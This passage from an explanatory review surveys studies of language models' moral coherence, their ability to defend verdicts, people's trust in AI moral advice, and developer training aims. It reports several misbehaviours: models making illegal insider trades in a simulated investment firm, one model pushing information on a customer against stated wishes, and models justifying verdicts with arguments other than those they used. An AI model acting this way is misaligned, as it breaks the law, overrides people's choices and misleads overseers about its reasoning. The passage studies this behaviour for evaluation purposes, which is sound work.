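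A coherent policy can also be a bad one. With the financial company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the customer what she wanted to know almost every time and Kimi K2.6 usually followed the instruction to send a link, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. A program that always did nothing would satisfy the first three conditions. Decisiveness isn't always a virtue either, because someone who chooses differently on different days is not necessarily making a mistake if both options are reasonable. Dependence on wording is harder to excuse, because two customers with the same problem would get opposite treatment for phrasing it differently, and the agent could not justify that by citing the phrasing.

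In the fourth condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different fault, which was taking openness too far. It sometimes insisted on giving the customer the company's information even after the legal team had said the information contained errors and she had said she would rather read the policy online. A person who valued openness because it helps customers would have seen that this reason no longer applied.

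### Whether a model can defend its verdict

The same three researchers also tested whether models could stand up for their answers. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave the nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and proceeded in four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict, along with its reasoning and a justification.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asks the critical questions that this type invites.
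3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately judge whether its claims are believable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion.

Someone who appeals to consequences, for example, has to say how likely they are and whether other consequences weigh against them. Both utilitarian and Kantian answers can pass. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed at any point in 89.6 per cent of cases, and people decided the rest.

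The table sets these failures beside the results of the coherence test.

| Model | Coherence score | Largest change from rewording (points) | Defences that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 88 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.73 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 99 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.68 | 73 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.67 | 46 | 12.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.66 | 86 | 7.5 |
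| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 77 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 | 75 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 97 | 1.0 |

Most models defended their verdicts well. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the simplest version of the facsimile problem did not arise on these dilemmas, because the models' arguments did not collapse when someone questioned particular steps. But a model that has learned to imitate moral arguments may also have learned to imitate replies to objections. GPT-5.4 almost never failed to defend a verdict, yet it had the lowest coherence score of the nine models. It could apparently argue well for whichever choice the wording had led it to make. The two tests used different dilemmas, so this comparison is only suggestive.

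Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a high failure rate, but it seldom contradicted itself or relied on false claims. It tended to qualify its position under questioning, and both judges marked this as leaving the conclusion without enough support. In a real conversation, someone who admits that an objection has force may be reasoning better than someone who never gives way. The researchers accept that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

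They also compared each model's reasoning before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. In the eight models whose reasoning they could examine, the earlier reasoning was slightly easier to defend. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each of these models used one type of argument to reach its verdict and another to justify it, so anyone who judges a model by its justification may be judging an argument it did not use. The justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the earlier reasoning did, perhaps because consequences are easier to explain briefly. Nobody outside OpenAI could make this comparison for GPT-5.4, because its reasoning was encrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries of their reasoning.

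### How people rate models' moral advice

People tend to be impressed by moral advice from language models. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2025 study in which Danica Dillion and colleagues found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. According to Kasat and colleagues, Basile Garcia and colleagues found in 2024 that people preferred models' moral judgements to human ones and were only modestly better than chance at telling the two apart.

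Whitby asked when people would accept a machine's moral judgement, and these findings suggest that many already would. They are much weaker evidence that machines are morally competent, because readers can assess only the text. Coherent and sympathetic language gives readers the impression of a mind, even when it is not sufficient evidence of one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this effect to seeing faces in clouds.

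### What developers aim for and how models act

Developers have mostly described their aims in terms of how models should behave. Libert and colleagues trace the prevailing standard to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers then trained models for these aims on people's ratings of the models' answers or, in a method called Constitutional AI, on another model's ratings guided by written principles. Much of this training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests and follow the developer's policies.

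This helps explain why the models in *MoReBench* were so much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations. The three aims can also conflict. The financial company's agent could help the customer more by answering her question, but obey the company more closely by sending her a link. Someone has to decide which matters more, and the model's training may have settled this without anyone intending it.

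A model's answers to questions about ethics also don't establish what it will do when given a task. Libert and colleagues tested an older group of models in a simulation where an AI agent at an investment firm can trade illegally on inside information. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to make the trade at every temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59 to 76 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5 per cent at the lowest temperature and 53 per cent at a middle one.

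Insider trading was equally wrong in all of those runs, and DeepSeek V3.1 presumably had the same information about the law in each. A bank that asked it whether insider trading is wrong would learn very little about how it would behave as a trader. The refusals are more reassuring, but they come from one well-known scenario, which may have appeared in some form in the models' training data. Developers have also released newer models since these studies, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. A company that wants to rely on a model would have to test the version it plans to use, with the settings and instructions it plans to use, on many wordings of the situations the model is likely to face.
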